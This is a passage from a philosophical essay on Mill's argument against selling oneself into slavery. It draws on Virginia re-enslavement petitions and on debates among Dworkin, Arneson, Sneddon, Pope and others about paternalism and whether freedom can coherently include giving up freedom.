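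The petitions support his view. The Library of Virginia's *A Guide to the Albemarle County (Va.) Petitions for Re-Enslavement, 1858-1864* (2025) describes five petitioners from one county. Nancy Martin had freed John Martin in her will, and he had stayed beyond the twelve months. His wife and two children were slaves, and he told the court he was "unable to purchase and unwilling to abandon" them. Satchell Grayson also could not bear to leave his wife and children. Mike Ailstock and a woman named Sylva, who both petitioned in 1864, had lived in the county all their lives. The court granted four of the five requests, and its decision on Grayson's does not survive. According to the Library of Virginia, few people across the state petitioned, and only a small share of them succeeded.

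The expulsion law only partly explains why free Black people petitioned for enslavement, because officials enforced it only occasionally. In *Bonds of Freedom* (2013), Maris-Wolf estimates that as many as 20,000 free Black people may have been living in Virginia illegally by 1860. Most of them neither left nor asked for a master, relying instead on neighbours and employers to protect them from prosecution. Those who petitioned were probably people whose protection had failed or seemed likely to fail.

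Not every petitioner faced expulsion. Walker Fitch, a labourer in his early twenties, told the Virginia legislature in 1861 that he was "weary of freedom" and wanted to belong to Michael Harman, who owned his wife and children and had employed him for several years. West thinks Fitch may have been acting sensibly, since his daily work would hardly change and he could live with his family instead of visiting them. But the whole petition is in Harman's handwriting, which makes her suspect that Harman simply wanted a valuable worker for nothing. No record of the result survives.

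Historians disagree about what the legislators wanted. Many have seen the 1856 act as a step towards enslaving the whole free Black population, and West thinks all the Southern states were moving in that direction. Maris-Wolf argues that this misreads Virginia's law, because its safeguards kept both slaveholders and the state from coercing anyone, and the state, if anything, tried to prevent self-enslavement. He may well be right about slaveholders, since the courts questioned each side separately and looked for fraud. But the safeguards did not remove the state's own threat to expel people under the expulsion law. A judge could conscientiously find that John Martin was acting freely, because he had no reason to count a valid statute as coercion.

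### Pressure without ignorance

Writers on slave contracts often mention ignorance and pressure together, but the case of Jeptha, Thaddeus and Timothy Chapman, three men enslaved together in Madison County, Virginia, shows why the two need separating. Isham Tatum's will provided for their freedom, which they gained when the youngest turned twenty-one in December 1857. That same month Tatum's executor, Nathaniel Tatum, asked the legislature for permission to sell them for the benefit of the estate, and it refused. The three men later signed a petition to become Nathaniel Tatum's slaves, saying that the law would otherwise make them leave Virginia.

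In March 1859 they asked to belong to Nathaniel Wayland instead of the master they had first chosen. According to the Library of Virginia, each explained that he might have signed the earlier petition "when he did not understand matters as well as now". The court agreed, and the 1860 census lists three men of about the right ages among Wayland's slaves. The delay gave them time to correct a mistake, as a soft paternalist would hope, but even with a better understanding of their position they chose slavery again, because the law was still driving them out.

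Most petitioners must have known what slavery was like, but they had no tolerable alternative. Many had been slaves or were married to slaves, and they often named a master for whom they had already worked. They had the first-hand knowledge that one of Feinberg's imaginary sellers would gain from a trial year of slavery.

Their choices also show that Mill's inference from what a person chooses to what is good for him establishes little when the alternatives are terrible. Martin's petition is good evidence that he preferred slavery near his wife and children to freedom without them, but it is no evidence that slavery was good for him or that he would have considered it if the state had let him stay.

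The record therefore supports a presumption that someone who offers himself as a slave is under severe pressure. The small number of petitions is part of the evidence, since nearly all free Black people kept their freedom even in a society that constantly harassed them. But a particular person might rebut this presumption. Rio's examples of people who sold themselves out of calculation are a reason not to treat every case as desperate. The American laws applied to one persecuted group, whose members got no money for the sale, so they provide almost no evidence about a secure person who would sell himself for ten million dollars. Feinberg's conclusive presumption therefore also needs his argument about the mistakes courts make.

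Debt bondage, in which people work to pay off a loan on terms that the lender controls, often combines pressure with deceit. At some brick kilns in Pakistan, workers accept an advance on their wages, after which the owner keeps dishonest accounts and the debt can pass to their children. These workers agreed to the advance, but not to the false accounts or the inherited debt. Some economists would not call bonded labour forced, because they hold that rational parties entered into it freely. Siddharth Kara, who has studied bonded labour in South Asia, criticises this position, and international law on trafficking partly supports him. Under a United Nations protocol of 2000, a victim's consent to exploitation is irrelevant if the trafficker obtained it by threats or deception, or by abusing a position of vulnerability.

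### Whether refusing the sale would have helped

Cancelling a sale returns a seller who acted in ignorance to a position he would have preferred if he had known the facts, but it may return a seller who acted under pressure to the position he was trying to escape. If the court had refused John Martin, he could have left his family, or stayed illegally and risked having the state sell him to a master he had not chosen. He would have lost what he thought was his best option, and the expulsion law would have remained in force.

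A void contract is usually less harsh than this, because it does not stop anyone from serving. Samuel Small, interviewed in the 1930s, recalled that his free father had worked unpaid for seven years on a Florida plantation because he would not leave Small's mother. A man in that position keeps his family and can still leave. But in Virginia, the legal status of a slave, not the work, entitled a freed person to remain, so an arrangement that the courts would not enforce could not have given Martin what he needed.

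A better argument for refusing such sales is that if slaveholders can acquire a worker by frightening him with expulsion, they have a reason to report him to the sheriff and support harsher laws. In Arkansas, the same statute threatened free Black people with expulsion and offered them the option of choosing a master. If no court would recognise the sale, that motive would disappear, and free Black people as a group might be safer, even though some individuals would lose their only way of staying at home. This argument relies on a guess about how slaveholders would have behaved, and it justifies the rule by the protection it gives to others, not by any defect in Martin's consent.

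The same trade-off arises with loans. If a court releases a bonded labourer after he has spent the advance, he is better off, but lenders may then refuse the next hungry family. Whether that family is worse off depends on what else is available to it, such as ordinary credit, poor relief, or paid work that it is free to leave. Virginia had a simpler remedy, because the legislature could have repealed the law of 1806. The liberty principle does not protect a state that drives people from their homes or a lender who falsifies accounts, because both harm other people. It is much less clear that the principle allows a court to overrule a person whom they have left with only bad options, if he understands his situation and has chosen the least bad one.

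## When the sale costs more freedom than it gives

A court could refuse to enforce a self-sale even if it accepted that the seller understood the sale and meant it. It might reason that he will have more freedom over the rest of his life if the sale fails, and that a society which leaves people alone out of regard for their freedom has no reason to help them get rid of it. This is the freedom-maximizing reading of Mill's passage. It fits his words better than the soft-paternalist reading does, because Mill says that the seller gives up all future use of his liberty in a single act and so defeats the purpose of letting him dispose of himself. But on this reading the law overrules a voluntary choice, so its defenders have to explain why the same reasoning does not justify overruling many other choices that leave people less free.

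### Dworkin's principle

Dworkin reached this reading in *Paternalism* after rejecting part of Mill's argument. Mill points out that a slave cannot leave, so his remaining a slave does not show that his position suits him. Dworkin thinks this is true but irrelevant, because the law limits the earlier choice to sell. The man makes that choice freely, and he may be right that it serves his interests. Dworkin concludes that the main reason for refusing the contract is to preserve the man's ability to make future choices.

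Dworkin draws from this a general principle that he calls very narrow. It permits interference with a person for his own good only when he keeps "a wider range of freedom" as a result. If, as Mill holds, being able to choose is good however unwise the choice, then anyone who cares about that good has a reason to protect a person's future ability to choose, even from the person himself. Dworkin says this part of Mill's thought allows more paternalism than one might suspect.

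Dworkin also looks for some form of consent, because he does not think a gain in freedom is enough by itself. Odysseus told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders, so they did him no wrong by ignoring them. Most people have never given such instructions about their own follies, but Dworkin argues that fully rational people, knowing how weak and ignorant they can be, would agree to let a legislature protect them in certain limited ways. He compares this to taking out insurance. People would want protection against decisions that are far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible, above all those that destroy the ability to keep making reasoned choices. His example is addictive drugs, but selling oneself for life fits this description at least as well.

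The comparison with insurance does not clearly support an absolute refusal. Dworkin thinks rational people would accept an enforced waiting period for suicide but not a complete prohibition. He also says lawmakers must use the least restrictive means available, even if it is expensive, and that it is better for two people to ruin themselves than for one to lose his liberty unjustly. Feinberg's hundred-to-one ratio for slave contracts, by contrast, strongly favored restriction. If a waiting period is enough protection for someone who wants to end all his choices by dying, it is hard to see why a would-be slave needs more. Dworkin could answer that voiding a contract is a much milder measure than forbidding an act, so it needs less justification.

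### Arneson's reply

Arneson defended Mill in 1980 and read Dworkin's essay as a rejection of Mill's ban on paternalism. In Arneson's rough summary, Dworkin concluded that the state may restrict people's liberty to improve their ability to lead rationally ordered lives. Arneson thought that the ban, on its best interpretation, could survive Dworkin's objections and was more appealing than Dworkin's alternative.

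Arneson's reply depends on distinguishing freedom, the range of opportunities a person has, from autonomy, the right to decide for oneself. A paternalist can increase someone's freedom by taking a decision away from him, but cannot increase his autonomy that way, because the decision was his to make. Arneson adds that a life can be a person's own without being rationally ordered. Someone may act on impulse and regret nothing, because impulsiveness is part of his settled character. Arneson also holds that a society will encourage individuality and new ways of living only if its ban on paternalism is uncompromising, which means letting some people come to harm.

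A defender of Dworkin might say that autonomy can also be lost. A slave's master will make thousands of decisions that would have been the slave's own, so a person who cares about autonomy should care about those too. Arneson's 2005 essay on Feinberg describes how a supporter of the ban on paternalism would answer, though it goes on to reject the ban. The supporter would say that a person's present self has authority over his future, including the authority to commit some or all of his later freedom. A middle-aged man still owes the money he borrowed at twenty, even if he now thinks the loan was foolish. In the same way, a young man who knowingly takes up smoking is entitled to decide for his older self, who will regret it. On this view, a person has the right to hand over his later decisions, and a state that stops him takes away a decision he never gave up.

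Arneson's distinction is the better account of the liberty principle. If Mill had wanted people to have as many options as possible, he would have had no reason to forbid compulsion that gives them more. But the distinction makes the slavery exception harder to explain. If a right to decide for oneself includes the authority to commit one's future, it seems to include the right to sell oneself. Arneson's comparison of slave contracts with usurious loans would apply to a seller forced into the bargain by poverty, but not to Feinberg's benevolent seller.

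### A utilitarian Mill

In *Autonomy, Slavery, and Mill's Critique of Paternalism* (2001), the philosopher Alan Fuchs tries to defend both Mill's principle of liberty and its slavery exception. He answers critics who say that Mill claims to be a utilitarian but really treats personal autonomy as the greatest good in itself. They point to the paternalistic measures Mill accepts and to his condemnation of lives without autonomy, such as a servile wife's, which seems inconsistent with the liberal view that the state should stay neutral about how people live. Fuchs argues that Mill is a consistent utilitarian because he links autonomy to utility conceptually, and that this explains the slavery exception and Mill's other departures from a blanket ban on paternalism. He thinks the critics miss this consistency because Mill implicitly uses "autonomy" in at least three senses.

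Writers use "autonomy" in quite different senses. Arneson treats it as a right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes it as a capacity to live by reasons and motives that are one's own and not the product of manipulation. It can also mean the kind of life someone leads when he uses that capacity. Selling oneself exercises the right, leaves the capacity more or less intact, at least at first, and ends that kind of life. A law that voids the sale therefore limits autonomy in one sense and protects it in another, and a person can consistently value both.

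A utilitarian has a good reason to value a life of one's own choosing above any single choice. The third chapter of *On Liberty* presents individuality as one of the elements of well-being, so for Mill such a life is part of happiness as well as a means to it. On this view, we should respect people's choices because doing so lets them live such lives, and we have much less reason to respect a choice that ends such a life for good. This explains the fourth step of Mill's argument, in which the seller defeats the purpose of leaving him free. But a utilitarian must give equal weight to everyone's happiness. If the price of one man's freedom would give several other people lives of their own choosing, their gains may be larger than his loss.

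### Sneddon's deep autonomy

In *What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?*, Sneddon (2001) argues that both Mill and Dworkin chose the wrong value. He thinks freedom matters only because it serves autonomy, which he divides into two kinds. A person has shallow autonomy in a particular choice when he acts on a desire he wants to have, such as a desire for coffee that he is content with. Deep autonomy, or self-rule, concerns his whole life. He has it when he asks whether his desires are worth having and which values he should live by, and then acts on the answers.

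A patient who leaves a treatment decision to her doctor gives up some shallow autonomy, but she may gain self-rule if good health lets her carry out her plans. Someone can also choose his coffee autonomously without having thought about his life. Sneddon holds that self-rule is clearly more important when it conflicts with shallow autonomy, and that the state may limit a choice to protect it.

His argument is about justice. He does not conclude that the law should refuse a self-sale on the grounds that it would reduce the seller's self-rule.

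1. We should treat people alike unless some relevant difference between them gives us a reason not to.
2. A person's moral status depends on facts about him, so it cannot change unless those facts change.
3. The right to direct one's own life depends on having the capacity for self-rule, which normal adults have because of how their brains are built.
4. A slave has the same capacity as his owner, so it is unjust to give the right to the owner alone.
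5. Signing a contract does not alter the seller's capacity, so he has the same right after he signs as before.

Sneddon's argument avoids comparing gains and losses. He accepts that slavery's bad consequences are part of what is wrong with it, but he says it would be unjust even if its consequences were good. He thinks freeing a dying slave shows real respect, even though the man will have no time to use his freedom. He also explains why someone might accept voluntary euthanasia but reject self-sale. Death destroys the capacity on which the right depends, so the right ends with it, whereas a slave keeps the capacity but others deny him the right.

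The fifth step is open to doubt. A woman who sells her house loses her right to live there without any change in her brain, because the sale itself changes what she is entitled to. To block the comparison, Sneddon needs to say that the right to direct one's own life depends only on the capacity for it, so that no agreement could affect it. That may be true, but it is very close to the conclusion he wants to reach.

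Self-sale also may not always set a shallow choice against self-rule. Sneddon describes it as "a shallowly autonomous act", but a man who has thought for ten years about what his life is for, and has decided to give it up for other people, has done the kind of thinking Sneddon calls deep. Sneddon allows suicide partly because someone can choose it after deep reflection on the values that shape his life. He can still argue that suicide and self-sale affect the capacity for self-rule differently, but not that this seller has failed to rule himself.

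His account replaces Mill's argument rather than interpreting it. Mill doesn't mention equal status in any of his six steps, and he had said that he would not rely on abstract right. An explanation closer to the text has to return to how much freedom the seller loses.

### Counting free years

Suppose a man with 40 years left to live sells himself into slavery. The buyer pays the price directly to the owners of three other slaves to free them. Each of the three would otherwise have spent 40 more years in slavery, and the owners do not use the money to buy replacements. If we count each year as either free or unfree, the man loses 40 free years and the other three gain 120 in total, a net gain of 80.

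A rule that maximized everyone's freedom would therefore favor the sale. It would also favor seizing the man if he refused, since the figures would be the same. Nobody who holds the liberty principle could accept that, and neither Mill nor Dworkin proposes such a rule. Mill says that the seller defeats the purpose of liberty "in his own case", and Dworkin's principle refers only to the freedom of that individual. So on this reading only the seller's own years can count, not the other 120. The law then refuses to enforce the contract for the sake of the seller's freedom, and three people stay in bondage because nobody will pay for a promise that can't be enforced.

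Counting only a person's own freedom also affects choices unrelated to slavery. Someone with 40 years left to live who makes a climb with a 1 percent risk of death loses, on average, 0.4 of a free year, or nearly five months. The table lists the figures for this and some other choices, before counting any new options they open up.

| Choice made by a person with 40 years left | Own free years | Other people's free years | Total |
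|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sale that frees three people | −40 | +120 | +80 |
| Self-sale with the price given to a friend | −40 | 0 | −40 |
| Expedition with a 50 percent risk of death | −20 | 0 | −20 |
| Two-year contract that takes up half his time | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Climb with a 1 percent risk of death | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |

Every entry in the second column is negative, so a rule aimed only at maximizing a person's own freedom would stop each of the five choices unless it opened up enough new options to make up for the loss. The contract does worse than the climb, but Ten objects that people make agreements of this kind all the time.

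Climbing does open up options, and a ban would take them away for all 40 years. If the climber runs the whole risk at the start, he can expect 39.6 years with climbing among his options, compared with 40 years without it under a ban. Permission therefore leaves him freer if climbing makes up more than 1 percent of his freedom.

There is no neutral way to find that percentage. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall examines what range of choice is best for a person but declines to give a formula for when a set of options is adequate or ideal. If we count activities, climbing is one of thousands and falls far below 1 percent, though it may be most of what this man lives for. Dworkin judges restrictions by how much the activity matters to the person. He thinks a seat-belt law is acceptable because wearing a belt is trivial and does not spoil the use or enjoyment of a car, while a ban on mountain climbing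 could deprive someone of an activity central to his idea of who he is.

Ten replies, on Mill's behalf, that many drivers who refuse to wear seat belts would say they dislike belts far more than other people suppose. We admire climbers and lone sailors, so we readily believe that what they gain is worth the danger. When we see no point in an activity, we assume the person doing it gets little from it. The weights given to options would then reflect the observer's values. If they reflect the person's own values, the climb is protected from interference, but the self-sale may be too. A man who cares more about freeing three people than about anything he could do in the next 40 years would give that one option more weight than all the others together.

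### A threshold for catastrophic loss

One way to separate the slave from the climber is to interfere only when the expected loss is very large. The slave's forty years would be above the threshold, while the climber's 0.4 years and the two-year contract would be below it. *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism* (Pope, 2002) describes two forms that such a threshold can take. In the first, autonomy protects risky decisions only up to a critical level of danger, so the seller never had a claim to make the sale. In the second, autonomy protects every decision, but other considerations outweigh it above that level, so the seller had a claim and the law overrides it.

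Arneson's later work supports the second form. He thinks it implausible that we must respect any right whatever the consequences, because infringements vary so much in seriousness. A seat belt law and a theocracy that dictates every important decision are both paternalistic, but the seat belt law hardly affects a person's control of his life. Arneson would override the right when the harm is great enough and the interference small enough. According to Pope, Feinberg moved some way towards this view in the last volume of his treatise, where he admitted that it was too extreme to give paternalistic reasons no weight, though he still gave them very little.

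The line is surprisingly hard to draw. A limit in years would have to be above 20 to allow the expedition. But then a man of seventy-five with ten years left could sell himself, and Mill's rule makes no exception for the old. So the limit would have to be a proportion of the freedom a person has left. The expedition puts half of it at stake, while slavery takes all of it at any age. But a dying patient who asks a doctor to end her life also gives up all the freedom she has left, even if only a few weeks of it. Richard Doerflinger, whom Sneddon criticizes, accepts this consequence and uses the law against self-sale to argue against assisted suicide. He says that anyone who thinks a slave is worse off than a corpse is ranking limited freedom below none.

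Many people rank slavery as worse, and not unreasonably, because a slave has to live through what has happened to him. But if that is why slavery is worse, the objection to it is about suffering or domination rather than the amount of freedom.

A proportional threshold explains why Mill tolerates ordinary contracts, since each takes only a small part of a person's freedom. It can also explain why he tolerates Mormon polygamy. One of his conditions for not interfering with the Mormons was that anyone dissatisfied could leave, so a wife did not lose her freedom for all her remaining years. But the threshold does not explain why a large loss of freedom should be decisive when a smaller one counts for nothing. Mill's passage also suggests no sharp line, since it treats slavery as the extreme case of something more general.

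### Benefits other than freedom

It seems more natural to count goods other than freedom. The worker gets wages and the climber gets to climb, and each may reasonably think himself better off with a little less freedom. This is the simplest explanation of why Mill would leave them alone, and it requires no threshold.

Unfortunately, the same reasoning applies to the slave. If income can make up for one lost year of freedom, there is no obvious reason why a large enough benefit could not make up for 40, and the man who frees three people by selling himself gets what he wants most. To insist that no benefit is ever worth a lifetime of freedom, a defender would have to overrule the seller's own considered judgement about what is good for him, which the liberty principle forbids.

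Feinberg thought the freedom-maximizing argument was a form of hard paternalism. As Pope reports his view, a person's future options are only one part of his good, alongside health and wealth, so protecting them against his will violates his autonomy just as protecting his health would. Pope agrees that the argument is paternalistic, but he doesn't reject it for that reason, because he thinks hard paternalism is sometimes right. He lists seven conditions for it, including that the harm is significant, the interference is likely to work, and no less restrictive measure is available. He also requires that the person's interest in the forbidden conduct be weak or irrational. The man who frees three people has a strong interest in selling himself, and it is not obviously irrational, so even Pope's defense of hard paternalism would probably allow the sale.

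### A general rule

The remaining reply is that legislators should not make these calculations for each person. Laws have to be fairly crude, as Arneson says, because the officials who apply them can be careless or corrupt, and because nobody can foresee all their effects. A legislature might therefore void every self-sale on the ground that nearly all of them take away far more freedom than they produce. Even if it counted everyone's freedom, the gains would equal the losses only if one seller in three used the payment to free three other people, and real sellers are unlikely to be so generous.

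Taken alone, this argument suggests an exception for sales that free other people. A court cannot know what a seller is thinking, but it can easily check whether three named people have gone free. A legislature that cared about the total amount of freedom could enforce those contracts and void the rest. To refuse, it would need another reason, perhaps that owners would hold more people in slavery if they knew that benefactors would pay to release them.

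The reply is more convincing when it begins with Mill's general ban on paternalism, which rests partly on his distrust of the public's judgement about personal conduct. An official who tried to maximize people's freedom would have to judge how much climbing contributes to a climber's life, or whether a clerk's salary makes up for her hours, and he would often be wrong. A legislature that wants to maximize freedom may therefore do best to forbid such calculations and let people make their own bargains. Self-sale is different because the loss of freedom is so plain that an official could hardly misjudge it. This agrees with Mill's remark that the ground for limiting the seller's power is "very clearly seen in this extreme case".

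Mill's *Principles* offers another reason for treating the cases differently. In the passage on irrevocable decisions, which Dworkin quotes, Mill says the presumption in favor of a person's own judgement holds only where that judgement rests on actual experience, and especially present experience. It does not hold where the person decides before having the experience and cannot reverse the decision even after finding it was a mistake. A clerk who learns that she dislikes her job can act on this when her contract ends, but a slave who regrets the sale has no such option.

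Of the three replies, only this one explains both why Mill leaves ordinary contracts alone and why he says the case of slavery is so clear, but it does so by giving up much of the original idea. It leaves ordinary contracts alone because officials judge other people's lives badly and people can correct their own mistakes, whether or not the contracts leave anyone freer. In the case of slavery, only the seller's loss of freedom is clear. An official can see at once that the man who frees three people will have no free years left, but he cannot tell from that whether the man is wrong to give them up for this purpose.

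## Whether freedom to give up freedom is a contradiction

The self-defeat reading is attractive because, if a freedom to give up freedom made no sense, a legislature could void every self-sale without weighing free years or judging anyone's purposes. It relies on the sixth step of Mill's argument, that a principle protecting freedom "cannot require that he should be free not to be free". The best test is a sale that removes the other possible objections. Suppose a man understands what slavery is, takes no payment, and will never regret his decision. He prefers to live under another person's orders and wants the arrangement to bind him for life. If the law should still refuse him, the reason must lie in the act of giving up freedom itself.

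A quick reader could take Mill's sentence to make any of three claims. The impossibility claim is that the man selling himself is attempting something logically impossible, like drawing a triangle with four sides. The purpose claim is that he can sell himself, but that letting him do so defeats the purpose of letting people choose. The no-duty claim, which is the weakest, is that the liberty principle does not require society to recognise the sale. If the sale were impossible, nobody would need a law against it, while the no-duty claim by itself leaves society free to recognise the sale or not.

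### What Mill says the principle cannot require

In Mill's sentence, "cannot" belongs with "require". He is saying that a principle does not make a certain demand, not that nobody can sell himself. Similarly, a rule that a public library must lend its books cannot require the librarian to lend one to a man who means to burn it. The man could burn the book, but a librarian who turns him away has not broken the rule, because its purpose is to let people read.

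The surrounding sentences also treat the sale as something that can happen. Mill writes that the seller "abdicates his liberty" and is afterwards "no longer free", and an impossible act could not have that result. *Mill on Slavery, Property Rights and Paternalism* (Pérez Salazar, 2021) quotes a similar passage from the *Principles* about contracts that "the law refuses to enforce", which implies that people can make them. It also quotes Mill's letter to the American economist Henry George about contracts that bound Chinese labourers to particular employers. Mill called such obligations a form of slavery and remarked that their legal invalidity "does not prevent them from being made".

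The next sentence of *On Liberty* is harder to explain: "It is not freedom, to be allowed to alienate his freedom." This looks like a definition on which permission to sell oneself is not freedom, which would be odd for Mill to adopt because a few pages earlier, in the case of the unsafe bridge, he says that liberty consists in doing what one desires. By that account, a man who desires to sell himself has more liberty at the moment of sale if nobody stops him.

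The word "alienate" suggests a better interpretation, because it is a legal term for transferring property. Anyone may write that his house now belongs to his neighbour, but ownership passes only if the law gives effect to such writing. Jurists call the ability to change people's legal rights a power and distinguish it from a liberty, which is the absence of a duty to refrain. On this interpretation, Mill's sentence is true and fairly modest, because the seller is asking for a legal power over his own status, and a principle that protects liberties does not automatically grant one.

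Mill's brief remarks on selling oneself into slavery have produced a small literature. *Freedom Not to be Free* (Archard 1990) takes its title from them. *More on Self-Enslavement and Paternalism in Mill* (Brown 1989), a discussion note in *Utilitas*, defends Mill's consistency, as Vinit Haksar had done in 1979. Brown identifies two main texts, the slavery passage and the pages on irrevocable decisions in the *Principles*. The second counts against the claim that freedom to give up freedom is a contradiction, because Mill distrusts irrevocable decisions there but never suggests that anyone who makes one is contradicting himself.

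### Acts that end the power used to perform them

People often use a power to end that same power, which is a reason to doubt the impossibility claim, whether or not Mill made it. On 11 December 1936, Edward VIII gave royal assent to an Act of Parliament under which he immediately ceased to be king. Only a king could give that assent, and by giving it he lost the ability to give another. Similarly, a chess player who delivers checkmate uses her right to move to end both players' right to move.

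A person can have a power at one time and lack it at another without paradox, so "he was free when he sold himself" and "he is not free now" can both be true. There would be a contradiction only if the man had to be free and unfree in the same respect at the same time, and a self-sale does not require that. Deriving a contradiction takes a further premise, such as that anyone who is free now must remain free for life. The sale would then be impossible, but only because the premise had already ruled it out.

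The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a puzzle of the same form in *The Concept of Law* (1961). If the British Parliament can make any law, can it make one that binds later Parliaments? Parliament might have unlimited power at every moment, in which case no earlier Parliament can have reduced it. Or its power might include the ability to limit itself, which it could fully use only once. Hart thought both ideas were coherent. Which one describes Parliament depends on the rule that courts and officials actually accept, not on logic.

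A person's freedom could likewise either renew each day, whatever he agreed to earlier, or include the power to give it up permanently. Libertarians, who begin with an unusually strong right to control oneself, disagree about which it is. Robert Nozick and Walter Block would allow voluntary slavery, while Murray Rothbard and Randy Barnett hold that some things are inalienable. Their disagreement suggests that the meaning of the word "freedom" does not settle the question.

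Isaiah Berlin's division of liberty into negative and positive does not produce a contradiction either. Negative liberty is the absence of interference by other people, and Berlin described it as "opportunity for action, rather than action itself". Permission to sell oneself adds one opportunity, and using it removes many later ones. Positive liberty is being one's own master. A slave lacks it, but it does not follow that a man who is his own master cannot decide to stop being so.

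Jean-Jacques Rousseau offered a better argument in *The Social Contract* (1762). He said that an agreement giving one side absolute authority and the other unlimited obedience is empty and contradictory. If everything the slave has belongs to his master, the slave has no rights against the master, so there is no longer an agreement between two people. Pérez Salazar, explaining Ten's interpretation, makes the related point that such a contract implies that the seller is no longer a person before the law.

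A self-sale is a peculiar contract, since one party stops being a party as soon as it takes effect. But a legal system can treat it as a completed transfer, like the sale of a house for cash, after which neither side owes the other anything. Virginia's 1856 law did this, and required no further promise from a petitioner once he had become a slave. Feinberg's imaginary buyer avoids the same difficulty by paying a third party in advance.

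Another, much older argument is that self-sale is impossible because it would mean handing over one's will, which nobody can do. *People and quotations about inalienability and inalienable rights* (2018) traces this argument back at least to the Stoics, and quotes Seneca's remark that a master may buy the body but that the mind "is its own master". A slave still has to decide, every time, whether to obey. But so does someone whom raiders have captured and sold, and that person is still a slave. Slave law gave the master control over where slaves lived and worked, whom they could leave and what they could own. A person can agree to give up control over all of these, even if his mind remains his own.

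One could instead argue that giving oneself up is wrong, without claiming that it is contradictory. The bioethicist Daniel Callahan calls it "a fundamental moral wrong" to give one's life and fate over to another person, whatever good comes of it. Sneddon, who quotes him, comments that Callahan does little more than assert this. Mill could not have used this claim, because he had promised to rely on utility and not on abstract right. He needs a premise about the purpose of people's freedom to choose.

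### Whether the sale defeats the purpose of choice

Mill supplies that premise in the fourth step, where he says that the seller defeats "the very purpose" of allowing him to dispose of himself. Whether he is right depends on what that purpose is, and *On Liberty* suggests two possibilities.

In the second step of the slavery argument, Mill treats choice as a means. We leave a person alone because he generally secures his own good best in his own way. If that is all choice is for, a final choice to give up choosing might serve the purpose very well. The man in the example finds decisions a burden and will be content under orders for the rest of his life. He is like someone who spends all his savings on the house he was saving for.

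Mill could reply that officials can almost never tell that a particular seller is like this. But that argument, like Feinberg's worry about courts' mistakes, is about evidence and does not support the idea that the act is self-defeating.

In the third chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill treats choice as more than a means. He writes that perception, judgement and even moral preference "are exercised only in making a choice", and that someone who lets the world choose his plan of life for him needs no faculty except "the ape-like one of imitation". Jonathan Riley (1998), in the *Routledge Philosophy GuideBook to Mill on Liberty*, interprets the slavery passage in this light. Riley takes self-development to be the essential ingredient of a person's well-being and the reason for not interfering with him. On this reading, since a slave cannot freely choose whether to remain one, his staying gives us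 no reason to presume that he is developing.

If choosing is part of a good life, the comparison with savings fails, because the man gives up part of that life and not only a means to it. He loses something valuable even if he never misses it. This version of the purpose claim is much stronger and best fits the rest of the book.

This argument is also harder to confine to slavery, since people surrender their choices in many other ways that Mill does not propose to stop. Someone who follows custom in everything lets others choose his life for him. Mill describes a Calvinist creed in which human goodness consists entirely of obedience, and he thinks it cramps and dwarfs the people who live by it, but he does not ask for a law against it. A monk may obey his abbot from the age of twenty until he dies. A heavy drinker may ruin his own judgement, and a suicide ends all his later choices. If the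 purpose of liberty is that people should exercise choice, all these people defeat it too.

Ten considers an argument for interfering in some of these cases. Nobody can develop in any direction without a minimum of mental and physical powers, so a law that stopped people from destroying those powers might help self-development more than it hindered it. He answers, as he does with seat belts, that only the person himself can judge whether the risk is worth taking. The would-be slave could say the same, since he may know that a life of obedience will leave some of his faculties unused and still prefer it.

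Another reason to be wary of such laws comes from a passage of the *Principles* that Ten quotes. Mill says there that preventing a person from acting on his own judgement always tends to "starve the development" of some of his faculties. He adds that a legal restraint that the person's conscience does not accept has something in it of "the degradation of slavery". So a government that forced conformists to think for themselves, or monks to leave their monasteries, would damage the capacity it hoped to protect.

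A defender of the purpose claim can reply that the purpose of liberty may be for people to keep the power to choose differently, whether or not they use it. That would distinguish the slave from the conformist and the monk, who keep this power, but not from the drinker, who may destroy his power to choose as thoroughly as any slave contract could. Mill would still not punish the drinker for drinking unless he harmed someone else.

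The purpose claim therefore cannot justify stopping people from ending their own power of choice, because it would then also justify stopping the drinker. But it could justify refusing to help them. The drinker can ruin himself without the state's help, whereas a man can become a slave in law only if a court recognises his new status. On this view, a court could refuse that recognition without the state also having to stop the drinker.

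### What society may decline to do

The no-duty claim is much easier to defend than the impossibility claim, but it seems to apply to every contract. If the liberty principle only limits compulsion, it does not require a court to enforce a lease either. Yet Mill would not be satisfied with a legal system that enforced no leases. He says that individual liberty implies a corresponding liberty for several people to settle their joint affairs by agreement, and that they should generally keep their agreements. A landlord and tenant can therefore appeal to their liberty when they ask for a court's help, and Mill has to explain why the would-be slave cannot do the same.

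The purpose claim explains the difference between a lease and a self-sale. A court that enforces a lease helps both parties carry out plans that they will go on making and revising, whereas enforcing a self-sale would help one of them stop making plans of his own. This connects Mill's fourth and sixth steps. Because the sale defeats the purpose of leaving people free, the principle that protects their freedom does not require anyone to recognise the sale. On this reading, "cannot require" states the no-duty claim, the purpose claim is the reason for it, and neither depends on the impossibility claim.

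Riley argues for the stronger conclusion that a society committed to liberty must refuse to recognise slave contracts, and that nobody has a right to "buy and control another's very person". He denies that the choice to sell oneself is purely self-regarding, because it challenges society's enforcement of equal rights to liberty. His main reason is that a society which recognised these contracts would have to hold unwilling slaves to them. This is a serious reason to void real contracts, but it does not apply to a man who will never be unwilling.

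The remaining part of Riley's argument concerns the buyer. Soon after the slavery passage, Mill says that the state must keep "a vigilant control" over any power it allows one person to have over another. He has husbands and fathers in mind, and he complains that most people value liberty less than power. The parties to a slave contract ask the state to create about as much private power as one adult could have over another, and the buyer cannot claim that power as part of his own liberty. This supports Riley up to a point. But the state can keep vigilant control over a power by allowing and supervising it, as Mill wanted it to do with parents. The argument therefore shows only that society would wrong neither party by refusing a contented slave who asks for recognition, not that it must refuse.

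### Rousseau and being forced to be free

In "J. S. Mill's Political Philosophy of Mind" (1972), Martin Hollis thought the last word on Mill's sentence belonged to Rousseau, who said that men must be "forced to be free". Rousseau was writing about a citizen who refuses to obey the general will, roughly the will of the whole people directed at their common good. The community compels him to obey, and Rousseau holds that this makes him free.

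The comparison is damaging if it is fair. Berlin thought that arguments of this kind had allowed rulers to coerce people while claiming to liberate them. If being compelled can count as being free, a principle of liberty no longer protects anyone from compulsion. Mill's remark that it is "not freedom" to be allowed to alienate one's freedom invites the comparison, because it seems to imply that a man who cannot have what he wants has lost no liberty.

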